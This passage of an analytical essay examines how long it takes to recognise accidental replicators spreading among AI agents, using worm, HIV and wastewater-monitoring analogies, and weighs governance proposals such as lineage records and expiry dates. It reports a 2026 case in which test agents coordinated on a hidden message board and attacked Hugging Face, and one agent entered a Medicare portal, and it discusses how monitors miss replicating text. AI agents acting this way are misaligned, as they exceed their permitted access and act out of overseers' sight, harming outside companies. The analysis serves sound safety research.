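2. Someone looks at the trace.
3. Someone compares traces from different times or places and sees that the thing is spreading.
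4. Someone works out that its own features help it spread.

Each step in noticing can fail on its own. A server may delete its logs after thirty days, before anyone reads them. An engineer who reads a file of working notes in one project has no reason to search other projects for it. Programmers probably like the file, so a company that finds it in 5,000 projects may mistake that for the full explanation and look no further.

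The recognition lag is the time from a replicator's first observable trace until someone understands that it is a replicator. This lag can be long even when the copies are public. The chatbot personas of 2025 had been multiplying on open forums for about five months before Lopez described them.

### How many copies there would be

Suppose monitoring covers a share s of the places where copies can be, and k sightings raise an alarm. If there are N copies, equally common everywhere, the monitored places contain about sN of them. The alarm therefore comes when sN = k, at which point there are about k/s copies. People then need some time L to work out what they have found, while the copies keep doubling every d. The number at recognition is

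N = (k/s) × 2^(L/d)

Here L is only the part of the recognition lag after the alarm. The rest is the time from the first sighting to the kth.

Suppose a replicator doubles every week, monitoring covers one place in 10,000, and an alarm requires ten sightings. The alarm would go off at about 100,000 copies, which a single copy reaches after 16.6 doublings, or about 17 weeks. If people take another eight weeks to recognize the replicator, the number of copies grows by a factor of 2^8 = 256, to about 26 million.

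Better monitoring helps less than one might expect. Watching ten times as many places brings the alarm forward by 3.3 weeks, and people could gain the same amount of time by working out sooner what the alarm means. Even if they monitored every place and the alarm came at ten copies, there would be 2,560 copies after an eight-week delay.

The formula fails if copies are concentrated where nobody looks. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes this weakness in network telescopes, which watch large blocks of unused internet addresses. A worm that picks targets at random hits a telescope with a probability proportional to the number of addresses the telescope watches, but a worm that takes its targets from a victim's address book may never hit one. A file that agents pass on within shared projects would spread more like the address-book worm, and could become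 common among one group of companies before anyone outside could see it.

Slow replicators have a different advantage, because their growth looks like everything else's. Suppose the number of agent projects doubles every six months and a file doubles every five. After thirty months there are 64 times as many copies of the file but also 32 times as many projects, so the file's share has only doubled. In general, if the background doubles every D, the share doubles every

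dD / (D − d)

which is thirty months here. For a file that doubles every week against the same background, it is just over seven days.

Delay also matters less when growth is slow. If a replicator population doubles every five months, it grows by less than a third during eight weeks of indecision. It becomes a serious problem only if people miss it for years.

### The Morris worm and HIV

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one Unix computer to another. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. As a result, copies piled up on the same machines and slowed them severely. Administrators noticed within hours, and by the next morning programmers at Berkeley were sending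 out fixes. A rough, often repeated estimate is that the program reached 6,000 machines.

Morris built the program to spread, so it wasn't an accidental replicator, but its copies piled up on machines by accident, and that led people to notice it. If the check for existing copies had worked as people would expect, each machine would have run a single inconspicuous copy, and people would probably have taken much longer to notice.

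Later worms left defenders even less time. Singh and colleagues report that Code Red took over fourteen hours to infect the vulnerable computers in 2001, and that Slammer took under ten minutes about eighteen months later. They cite simulations in which defenders can contain a worm like Code Red if they can recognise its traffic within an hour. They may have only sixty seconds for Slammer. Recognising a worm didn't end the outbreak, either. Despite heavy news coverage of Code Red, owners repaired fewer than 2 per cent of infected machines each day.

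HIV spread among people for decades before anyone knew it existed. The virus accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can use the differences between two samples to estimate roughly when they had a common ancestor. By this method, *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses* estimates that HIV-1 was in humans by about 1890 to 1930, or earlier. Kinshasa was its main centre by 1950, according to *Enhanced Heterosexual Transmission Hypothesis for the Origin of Pandemic HIV-1*. *Viral Phylodynamics* (Volz, Koelle and Bedford, 2013) cites a study of 74 North American samples that dates their common ancestor to 1968. Doctors in Los Angeles reported the first five recognised cases of AIDS in June 1981, and researchers isolated the virus in 1983.

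The oldest preserved samples date from 1959 and 1960, more than twenty years before anybody knew of the virus and could test for it. Doctors also saw patients with AIDS, but these patients died of known infections such as tuberculosis, so their deaths already had an explanation. The Los Angeles cases stood out because the patients were young men who had a rare pneumonia and no known reason to get it.

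HIV could become a catastrophe even while spreading slowly. One infection becomes a million after twenty doublings, which takes fifty years if the number of infections doubles every two and a half years on average.

The illness also comes late, typically about ten years after infection in people without treatment. When a replicator has a doubling time d and does visible harm only after a delay τ, there are about 2^(τ/d) copies for each one old enough to have done any. With a ten-year delay and a doubling time of two and a half years, there are 16 infections for each one old enough to have caused illness. If the number of copies of a file of working notes doubled every month, and the weakness the file introduced took six months to cause trouble, there would be 64 copies for each one old enough to have caused any.

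### A delay inside an AI company

Nobody has measured how long it takes to recognize an accidental replicator that has caused serious harm, but incidents in 2026 show how long an AI company can take to understand what its own agents are doing. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started these agents itself and they were not replicators, so the case is useful only for its dates, which come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

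| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| About 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using the resulting message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; the leaders in charge of incident response are still unaware of the message board |
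| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

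The delay was seven days from the end of the attack, or 69 days from the first note. In 69 days, a replicator that doubled every week would have grown about 930-fold. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms and its staff had looked at the traces, but the people who saw the message board didn't treat it as urgent, and those who could have acted didn't know about it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

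In another case, which took longer to notice, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the company found out in August.

These delays would probably be longer for an accidental replicator. The agents were on OpenAI's own systems, where it could in principle see everything, and they broke into another company, which is something security staff look for. OpenAI couldn't see every copy of a useful file on thousands of other people's computers, and security staff wouldn't be looking for one. However, OpenAI says it is adding monitoring and centralising its incident response, so its delays may now be shorter than they were in mid-2026.

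### Finding content that turns up everywhere

Most security software compares what it sees with a list of known threats, which is no help with something new. Singh and colleagues built a system, Earlybird, that needs no such list. It relies on the fact that some of a worm's code is usually identical in every copy, and that ordinary traffic rarely carries the same string from many senders to many receivers. Earlybird works as follows:

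1. It takes short strings of bytes from the packets of data that cross a network.
2. It counts how often each string occurs and sets aside those that stay below a threshold of three.
3. For the remaining strings, it counts how many different machines send and receive them.
4. When a string has at least 30 senders and 30 receivers, it reports the string and can write a rule to block it.

Counting how often each string repeats rules out nearly all of them. In one test, more than 97 per cent of strings occurred no more than twice in a minute. Most of the rest can be ruled out by counting the machines that send and receive each string. After ten minutes, more than 1,000 strings had at least two senders and two receivers, but only five or six had 30 of each, and two of those came from live worms. Earlybird took up to five seconds to catch Slammer with a threshold of 30, compared with one second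 with a threshold of two.

Over eight months on part of a university network with about 5,000 machines, Earlybird detected every outbreak reported on public security mailing lists. It caught one new worm, Kibvu.B, after 37 attempted infections in 40 minutes. A system that only counted repeats might have missed a worm that made so few attempts.

So software can detect from the traces that something is spreading, but it can't determine why. Earlybird also flagged spam and more than 2,000 combinations of standard message headers. It flagged some BitTorrent files at the height of their popularity too, because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from many other users, which produces traffic much like an outbreak. Singh and colleagues whitelisted most of the false alarms, which worked because the same few kinds kept recurring.

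Earlybird's designers recognised that it can't find a common string if a worm rewrites all its code in every copy, or if encryption hides the content.

### Finding growth in sewage

In *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed sequencing all the genetic material in samples of sewage and river water to detect any spreading organism, known or unknown. Software would cut the sequences into overlapping fragments of about 30 to 40 letters, count each fragment in every new sample, and test whether any count had begun to grow exponentially compared with a stable reference. The counts for all the fragments of a spreading virus would rise together, so the software could join overlapping fragments to reconstruct part of the genome.

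According to the proposal, this could reliably detect any such agent within days or weeks of its arrival, and an American pilot would cost $700 million a year. Inspectors would test the monitoring's sensitivity by secretly releasing known amounts of foreign DNA and checking whether the laboratories found it.

Sewage monitoring has caught an outbreak before anyone fell ill, but the laboratory was looking specifically for the virus it found. In 2013, Israel's monitoring detected poliovirus in the town of Rahat, and health officials started a vaccination campaign before any child was paralysed.

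Looking for growth of any kind has proved much harder. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) had a prototype that flagged sequence fragments that were becoming more abundant. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the team had since tried the method on 84 billion pairs of sequence reads from one city. The software found growing organisms, but it also found so many short sequences growing exponentially that the team couldn't assemble them all and moved its effort to other methods. Presumably most came from harmless microbes, since some microbe populations in a sewer are always growing.

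A separate detector for signs of genetic engineering had by then processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads, about one for every two billion pairs, but most were false alarms. Another 43 were what the team calls "benign positives", which came from engineered genomes but posed no danger. Most of these were contamination from other work in the laboratory.

The project now belongs to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its network covered twenty American cities by October 2025. *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, a SecureBio paper, lists two uses for the data: finding known pathogens and finding engineered sequences. It does not list growth detection. By March 2026, alarms were threatening to overwhelm the reviewers, but SecureBio had cut their work by about 80 per cent by having AI models handle the clear cases (SecureBio, 2026). Its fastest time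 from taking a sample to notifying health officials was seven days, for measles.

The project has also measured s in the formula. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a standard figure, the fraction of reads that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people have it. If this fraction were one in ten million, a typical sample of a billion read pairs would contain about 100 from the virus. An alarm set to go off at ten viral read pairs would do so when one person in a thousand was infected, or 1,000 people in a city of a million. No one has a comparable figure for text that passes between AI agents.

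### Whether either method would work on text and agents

Text is much easier to monitor than sewage in one respect, because a company that runs commercial models handles everything its customers' agents read and write through them. If one company served a fifth of all agent jobs and counted the fragments in them, s would be 0.2, and ten sightings would mean only about 50 copies. But the company would not see any text from agents that run on openly available models elsewhere.

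Privacy is harder to protect in agents' files than in sewage, which mixes material from thousands of people so thoroughly that nobody can pick out one of them. An agent's files may contain a customer's accounts or medical letters. A company could store scrambled fingerprints of text fragments instead of the text, and Earlybird already uses fingerprints to save time and memory, but anyone with access to them could still check whether a particular sentence had passed through the system.

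Counting repeated text fragments would easily find a line like "keep this file in every new project" if agents pasted it unchanged into thousands of projects, but would miss it if each agent reworded it. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with worms that rewrite themselves. Software could compare meanings instead, but it would also match texts that different models had written independently. People couldn't rule out that explanation for the similarities between chatbot personas.

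False alarms would be common because much harmless text is both frequent and widespread. Software licences appear in millions of projects. A platform's instruction file can put the same phrase into every agent's posts, as Moltbook's did with "my human". Software updates are less of a problem when everyone downloads them from the publisher, since Earlybird looks for many senders as well as many receivers. But updates are also distributed inside other packages and in copies of whole projects, which gives them many senders.

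A whitelist would handle licences and updates from known publishers, but it would be much less effective against anything that had only just become popular. It would also miss a replicator inside a trusted package.

Looking for growth would raise other false alarms. Mentions of news stories and product names grow exponentially for a while. When a company releases a new model, phrases the model uses often may appear in millions of texts within days, though none of those texts was copied from another. Many other alarms would correctly detect harmless replicators, such as jokes, recipes and handy bits of code, which spread because people like them. Benign positives are a minority of SecureBio's alarms, but they could easily be the majority in text.

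Each false alarm adds to the lag. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 harmless fragments and one dangerous replicator, and reviewers check 200 a day in random order. They will take 25 days on average to reach the replicator, and if it doubles every week, it will have multiplied about twelvefold by then. If AI models correctly dismissed 80 per cent of the harmless fragments, the average wait would fall to five days, less than the replicator's doubling time. That assumes the models don't also dismiss the replicator or follow its instructions. Following them is a real possibility if the replicator is a text that spreads by instructing language models.

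Detectors could exclude many false alarms by following chains of copying. Singh and colleagues mention security software that flags a program when it sends out data from the same part of memory where it just received some. Similarly, a detector for agents could record when an agent writes something it has recently read. One instance means little, since agents quote documents all the time. But a chain of six agents with unrelated owners would distinguish real copying from phrases a new model tends to produce, or from a single company sending the same text to everybody.

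Where copies vary, researchers could also draw a family tree, as others have done with chain letters and viruses. Volz and colleagues explain that a rapidly growing population produces a star-like tree with long outer branches, because most lines separated early, when there were few copies. In April 2009, researchers used eleven samples of a new swine influenza to date its common ancestor to 12 January or earlier. But different histories can produce the same tree. A ladder-like shape may result from selection favouring a series of new variants, or from a few copies happening to start each new outbreak.

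An experiment would be a more reliable way to test whether a particular feature helps the file spread. Researchers could give 100 agents the file with the suspicious line and another 100 the file without it. If 60 agents in the first group passed the file on and 20 in the second did, the line would clearly matter. This is easier with agents than with people, because researchers can start fresh agents whenever they like. But researchers would have to suspect the file before they could run such an experiment.

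Either method might therefore detect text that agents copy word for word through a few large services. The evidence so far gives much less reason to expect either method to detect text that agents reword or share on private machines.

### Systems that nobody suspects

The benign-looking systems that worried Krueger get the least scrutiny because companies test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and security teams look for hostile behaviour. An agent that writes helpful notes shows neither, and if use of the notes doubles every month, the product team will probably report the growth as a success.

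An innocent explanation can also end an investigation early. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to a test the company was running on purpose. They were right, but the explanation presumably made the activity seem less urgent than it was.

Neglecting benign systems can be sensible even if most harmful replicators will come from them. Suppose there are 1,000 risky systems, of which one in 100 will produce a harmful replicator, and a million benign ones, of which one in 10,000 will. An inspector who can examine only a few systems should choose risky ones, because each inspection is a hundred times more likely to find something. But the benign systems will produce 100 harmful replicators, compared with ten from the risky ones.

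A sceptic can reply that none of this matters much, because a replicator large enough to do serious harm is hard to miss. People noticed the Morris worm because it brought computers to a halt. Copies that use a lot of computing power increase somebody's bills, and fast physical replicators would be detectable by their waste heat. People who are suffering losses also have a strong reason to find out why.

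This is a good argument about harms that grow with resource use, but not all harms do. If agents read each of the 26 million copies in the earlier example once a day, the bills would hardly change, even if every copy contained an instruction to skip a security check. HIV was also easy to miss, at least while its victims were dying of diseases that doctors already knew.

The argument also shows only that someone will notice eventually. If serious harm begins at H copies, the time between the alarm and the harm is

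d × log2(Hs/k)

With the earlier figures and an H of ten million, this gives people 6.6 weeks to understand the alarm. If the replicator doubled every day, they would have 6.6 days, which is less than SecureBio's best time for reporting a virus it already knew.

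## What could be done before a case appears

Shah told Krueger that the worry wouldn't change what he did unless someone named a specific replicator that would plausibly exist. But some precautions don't require knowing which replicator will appear, just as a fire door works whatever started the fire. We can judge the proposals for AI by whether they would stop or reveal a replicator that nobody intended. The file of working notes, one version of which told agents to keep it in every new project, is a useful test case.

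### Central control of reproduction

In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's most important recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete". Müller and colleagues set this standard because they expect any imperfect control to favour whatever escapes it.

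Eiben and colleagues had already proposed central control for evolving robots, including a "kill switch" to stop all reproduction. Central control is harder to apply to software because, unlike robots, it can be copied without a factory. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it with one command, and the few text files that define an OpenClaw agent would fit in an email.

Complete control of a model that is already public is therefore close to impossible. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring the rules. The probability that all of them obey is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. The Foresight Institute, which published guidelines for nanotechnology in 2000, similarly warned that a treaty ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

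But control doesn't have to be complete to stop a weak replicator. If it blocks a share c of all copying, R falls to R(1 − c), which is below 1 when

c > 1 − 1/R

If R is 1.1, blocking just over 9 per cent of copying brings it below 1. If R is 2, it takes just over half. Since resistant variants are less likely while there are few copies, Müller and colleagues' standard makes more sense for a large, varied population than for a new accident. The formula holds only if the control affects all hosts equally. If the control doesn't reach some hosts, and they copy only from each other, R among them doesn't change.

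The more serious problem is the control's scope. A rule about the reproduction of AI systems wouldn't cover the file of working notes. Treating variants as genetic material wouldn't cover it either if that applies only to altered or merged models.

### The evolvability risk assessment

Rana and Singh include more than models. In their July 2026 letter to PNAS, they propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that developers would add to their existing risk management. Developers already test how capable, biased or deceptive a model is. Rana and Singh want them to examine the whole system around the model and ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to look for:

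1. Replication: the system can copy itself or create new instances on its own.
2. Persistence: prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts carry over to later versions.
3. Variation: something changes these parts, for example by rewriting them or merging models.
4. Selection: some versions do better than others because of rewards, popularity, sales or success at avoiding detection.
5. Access: the system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

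The middle three are close to Lewontin's conditions. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as an example of why the assessment is urgent. In this recent project, an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

They argue that regulators need measurable thresholds, but they propose yes-or-no conditions for release rather than a numerical scale. They don't specify how many of the five properties would be too many, or whether some count for more. Under the conditions, agents must not acquire cloud resources by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised. Each variant must have a digital signature that its developer can revoke, and must run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Developers must keep independent logs of high-risk actions and pass shutdown tests they specified in advance. Developers of high-impact systems would also keep lineage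 records of their prompts, memories, tools and models.

Suppose, for example, that a company rents out programming agents. It starts a new agent for each job and shuts it down afterwards. The agent works in a sandbox, and the company transfers the finished work to the customer's project. Agents can read web pages and save useful files to a shared library, which ranks files by how often agents use them. An assessor goes through the five properties twice, once for the agents and once for the files.

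| Property | Agents | Files in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, the company starts each one | Yes, agents copy them into new projects and save new versions |
| Persistence | No, each agent ends with its job | Yes, files outlast the job |
| Variation | Only when the company updates the agents | Yes, agents edit what they copy |
| Selection | Only when the company chooses an update | Yes, the ranking favours popular files |
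| Access | Yes, through the web and finished work | Yes, through the projects that contain them |

The agents look safe, but the files have all five properties. Rana and Singh's wording could mean that either the files or the agents replicate. They count memories, tools and code as heritable, which fits the files, but "instance creation" suggests that the agents replicate. An assessor who examined only the agents would miss the file of working notes.

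The platform could also meet every condition for release. Its agents don't rent servers or deploy themselves, they stop when told to, and the company can revoke any version. But copying a note isn't a high-risk action, so it doesn't have to be logged, and the note stays in customers' projects after the agents have stopped.

The lineage records would be much more useful. If the company records which file each new file came from, it can count descendants without knowing what kind of replicator to look for. Suppose agents made 400 copies of a note in March and later made 600 new ones from those 400. R is then 1.5, even if the agents reworded the note along the way. Rana and Singh don't mention R, but it would be a natural scale for their assessment.

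For this to work, the company would have to record what each agent had read before it wrote a file, since an agent may rewrite a note instead of copying it. The records would also cover only the company's own platform. If a customer's project is public and another company's agents copy the note from there, neither company can see the note's whole family tree.

### Oversight of open-ended systems

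Sheth and colleagues propose several measures specifically for open-ended systems. One is hierarchical oversight, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks every artefact and passes suspicious ones to a person or to a monitor that uses more. This makes it practical to check large numbers of artefacts, but the monitors still need a way to identify the suspicious ones. A file of helpful notes would probably pass the first check, because nothing is wrong with it until hosts start copying it.

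Limits on the search itself might help even less. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping new artefacts within a set distance of earlier ones, and giving the system a complexity budget so that people can keep up with what it makes. But a replicator can be familiar and simple, like the instruction "Keep this file in every new project", and short messages survive careless copying better than long ones. A complexity budget could even make replicators more common if it led a system to write shorter texts.

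A fixed rule against requests to be copied would catch this line, but it would also flag many software licences. It would miss anything that spreads without a request, such as a shelf bracket design that people copy because it prints in half the time.

Their most promising ideas for this purpose involve simulation. They suggest testing artefacts in a sandboxed model of the world, and having a second open-ended system search for harmful artefacts before the main system reaches them. Developers could adapt this to replicators by giving each new artefact to simulated hosts and measuring how often the hosts pass it on. This would test for copying directly, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated hosts resemble real ones.

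Sheth and colleagues accept a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which a system cannot have all three at once. They say it is better to design open-ended systems to be safe from the beginning, in reply to the view that safety work should wait until such systems pose concrete dangers. Shah's position is close to that view.

### Searching without touching forbidden results

For the problem of finding good designs without ever trying out a catastrophic one, which they call selective discovery, Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible results into niches and keeps the best result found in each. In an earlier experiment with this algorithm, the results were computer-generated pictures and the niches were kinds of object that an image-recognition program could identify. The benchmark would work roughly like this:

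1. Researchers give the search a list of wanted niches and a list of forbidden ones.
2. The search repeatedly selects pictures, alters them and scores the new versions.
3. It succeeds if it finds high-scoring pictures for all the wanted niches without ever finding one for a forbidden niche.

Suppose the search has to produce good pictures of dogs but never a good picture of a wolf. Altering a picture of a husky could produce a wolf, so the search might do better to start from a poodle. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that algorithms could use such relationships between niches. In a simpler version, a search would look for as many new ways as possible for a robot to move, without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

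The benchmark is easier than the real problem because the researchers can name the forbidden niches in advance. The image-recognition program can also score a picture by itself, but a file's spread depends on its hosts. Developers could define the forbidden region as anything with an R above 1 among simulated hosts. A good search would then learn which features make copying likely and avoid them in anything it released.

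Even a perfect record in simulation would leave some doubt. Let p again be the share of artefacts that can spread. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding none in n independent tests, equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If a developer tests a million artefacts and none spreads, p could still plausibly be as high as three in a million. Ten million releases might then include thirty replicators. The test would still be useful because it would rule out higher rates, and nobody has a comparable upper limit for p today.

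### Dependence on something missing from nature

The Foresight guidelines grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey that included Drexler. The participants wanted to make sure that no machine could replicate after escaping, rather than predict which machine might escape. The Foresight Institute recommended that artificial replicators depend entirely on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in any natural environment. It also suggested making replicators depend on broadcast instructions, building in termination dates and keeping audit trails.

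It also recommends encrypting a machine's blueprint to prevent evolution. Any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint, so each copy would be either exact or useless, and selection would have no working variants to act on. Perfect copies can still spread, so this would work best together with a missing vitamin.

In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) uses "vitamin architecture" to mean that a replicator depends on a substance its surroundings lack. Xenobots have this dependence by luck, because they can't reproduce without thousands of loose frog stem cells, but AI-designed phages don't have it if the bacteria they infect are common outside the laboratory.

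The guidelines are written for people who know they are building a replicator, so they don't cover accidents. Nobody would think to add a safeguard such as a vitamin dependency to a file of notes. To cover accidents, the safeguard would have to be the default for everything an AI system makes.

Expiry dates would be one way to do this for files. Suppose every file that an agent writes expires after thirty days, each copy keeps the original's date, and agents ignore expired files unless a person renews them. If the number of copies doubled every five days, it would reach 64 by day thirty, when all the copies would expire and the copying would stop. In Dawkins's terms, the expiry date would turn a potential germ-line replicator into a dead-end replicator.

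This would work only on platforms that enforced the dates, and an agent that retyped a note without its date would start a new line of copies. People would also renew files they liked, including harmful ones. But they would at least have to look at each file first, and a request to renew 64 files with a common origin might make someone curious.

Foresight hoped that researchers would adopt such rules voluntarily, and biology offers some support for this. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their work for review under the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, although they didn't have to. The precedent is imperfect, because biologists already had recombinant DNA when they wrote those guidelines, while nobody had built a molecular replicator in 1999. Jacobstein reports that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation made the nanotechnology guidelines harder to accept.

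### What existing rules cover

Most existing rules on self-replication concern AI systems that copy themselves. In 2024, an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, also from 2024, mentions models that copy themselves as a possible systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-replication as one way people might lose control of a model.

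Company policies have had much the same focus. By early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated autonomous replication as a serious risk in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and moved autonomous replication from the risks with set thresholds to a list of risks that needed more research.

The tests behind such policies are equally narrow. All 86 tasks in RepliBench, the AISI suite developed by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, concern a model's ability to copy itself.

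Some broader provisions might apply to by-products. The EU code requires companies that sign it to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. If a copied note disabled security checks in thousands of projects and attackers exploited the gap, the company behind the model might have to report it. But that obligation begins when someone has suffered harm and traced it to the model, which may be long after the note started to spread. Rana and Singh similarly criticize current frameworks. They think monitoring and human oversight remain necessary but won't by themselves show when a single AI system has become a population of persistent agents that people or circumstances can select among.

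A small change would extend these rules to by-products. Developers who already test whether a model can copy itself could also measure how often their agents keep and pass on what they read. A regulator could ask for that rate without first deciding which texts are dangerous.

### Who would pay

Copying is so common in computing that a broad limit on it would affect almost everyone. Backup programs copy files every night. Many websites automatically start extra copies of their software when traffic rises and shut them down later. A rule against systems that create instances of themselves would cover these websites, although they can't change what they copy. A narrower rule might apply only when copying is automatic, copies can vary and some versions spread more than others. It would exempt most ordinary software but still cover the library of agents' notes.

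Central control of AI models would be hardest on people who use open weights. A university group that wanted to alter a model and publish the result would need permission, while a large company could keep copying its own models under licence. Established companies might welcome that, since it would hold back competitors. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies, one where scientists share everything and one where a central agency controls their research. The first would publish some discoveries that it shouldn't, and the second would make far fewer discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best point between the two.

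Strict rules can also make the problem worse. Jacobstein argues that people will ignore guidelines they find too restrictive, and that countries following them will fall behind countries that don't. An accidental replicator may be as likely to come from a careless group as from a careful one, so a rule that only careful groups obey would leave much of the risk.

Limits on sharing between agents also slow them down, because agents save time by using each other's notes. *Instrumental succession*, a recent paper on the transfer of agency to AI, favours keeping humans in the loop but argues against unnecessary technical blocks on communication between AI systems. Lineage records and expiry dates fit that view better than a ban on shared libraries would, because they still let agents exchange files.

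The price of a measure also determines how likely an accident must be to justify it. If a measure costs C a year and reduces the chance of an accident by a fraction f, and an accident would cost H, the measure pays for itself when the annual probability of an accident is above

C / (fH)

Suppose an accident would cost $50 million and either of two measures would halve the risk. Record-keeping that costs $20,000 a year would be worthwhile if the annual probability of an accident were above one in 1,250. A system of control that costs $20 million a year would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 80 per cent. Nobody knows the real probability, so record-keeping is much easier to defend. Müller and colleagues' appeal to precaution doesn't change this, because the principle they quote applies only to cost-effective measures.

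Shah was right that a vague danger can't justify expensive action, but some cheap measures would be useful even if accidental replicators never appeared. For example, a company with lineage records could find every project that had inherited a bad instruction, whether the instruction came from an accident, an attacker or an ordinary programming mistake.

However, the company that keeps the records wouldn't get all the benefit. If a file leaves its platform and damages other people's projects, those people bear most of the loss, so the company has less reason to spend money preventing it. The Foresight Institute suggested insurance discounts for organisations that followed its guidelines. An insurer could offer the same to agent platforms that keep lineage records, but the platforms would have little reason to buy the insurance unless they were liable for what their agents' files do elsewhere.
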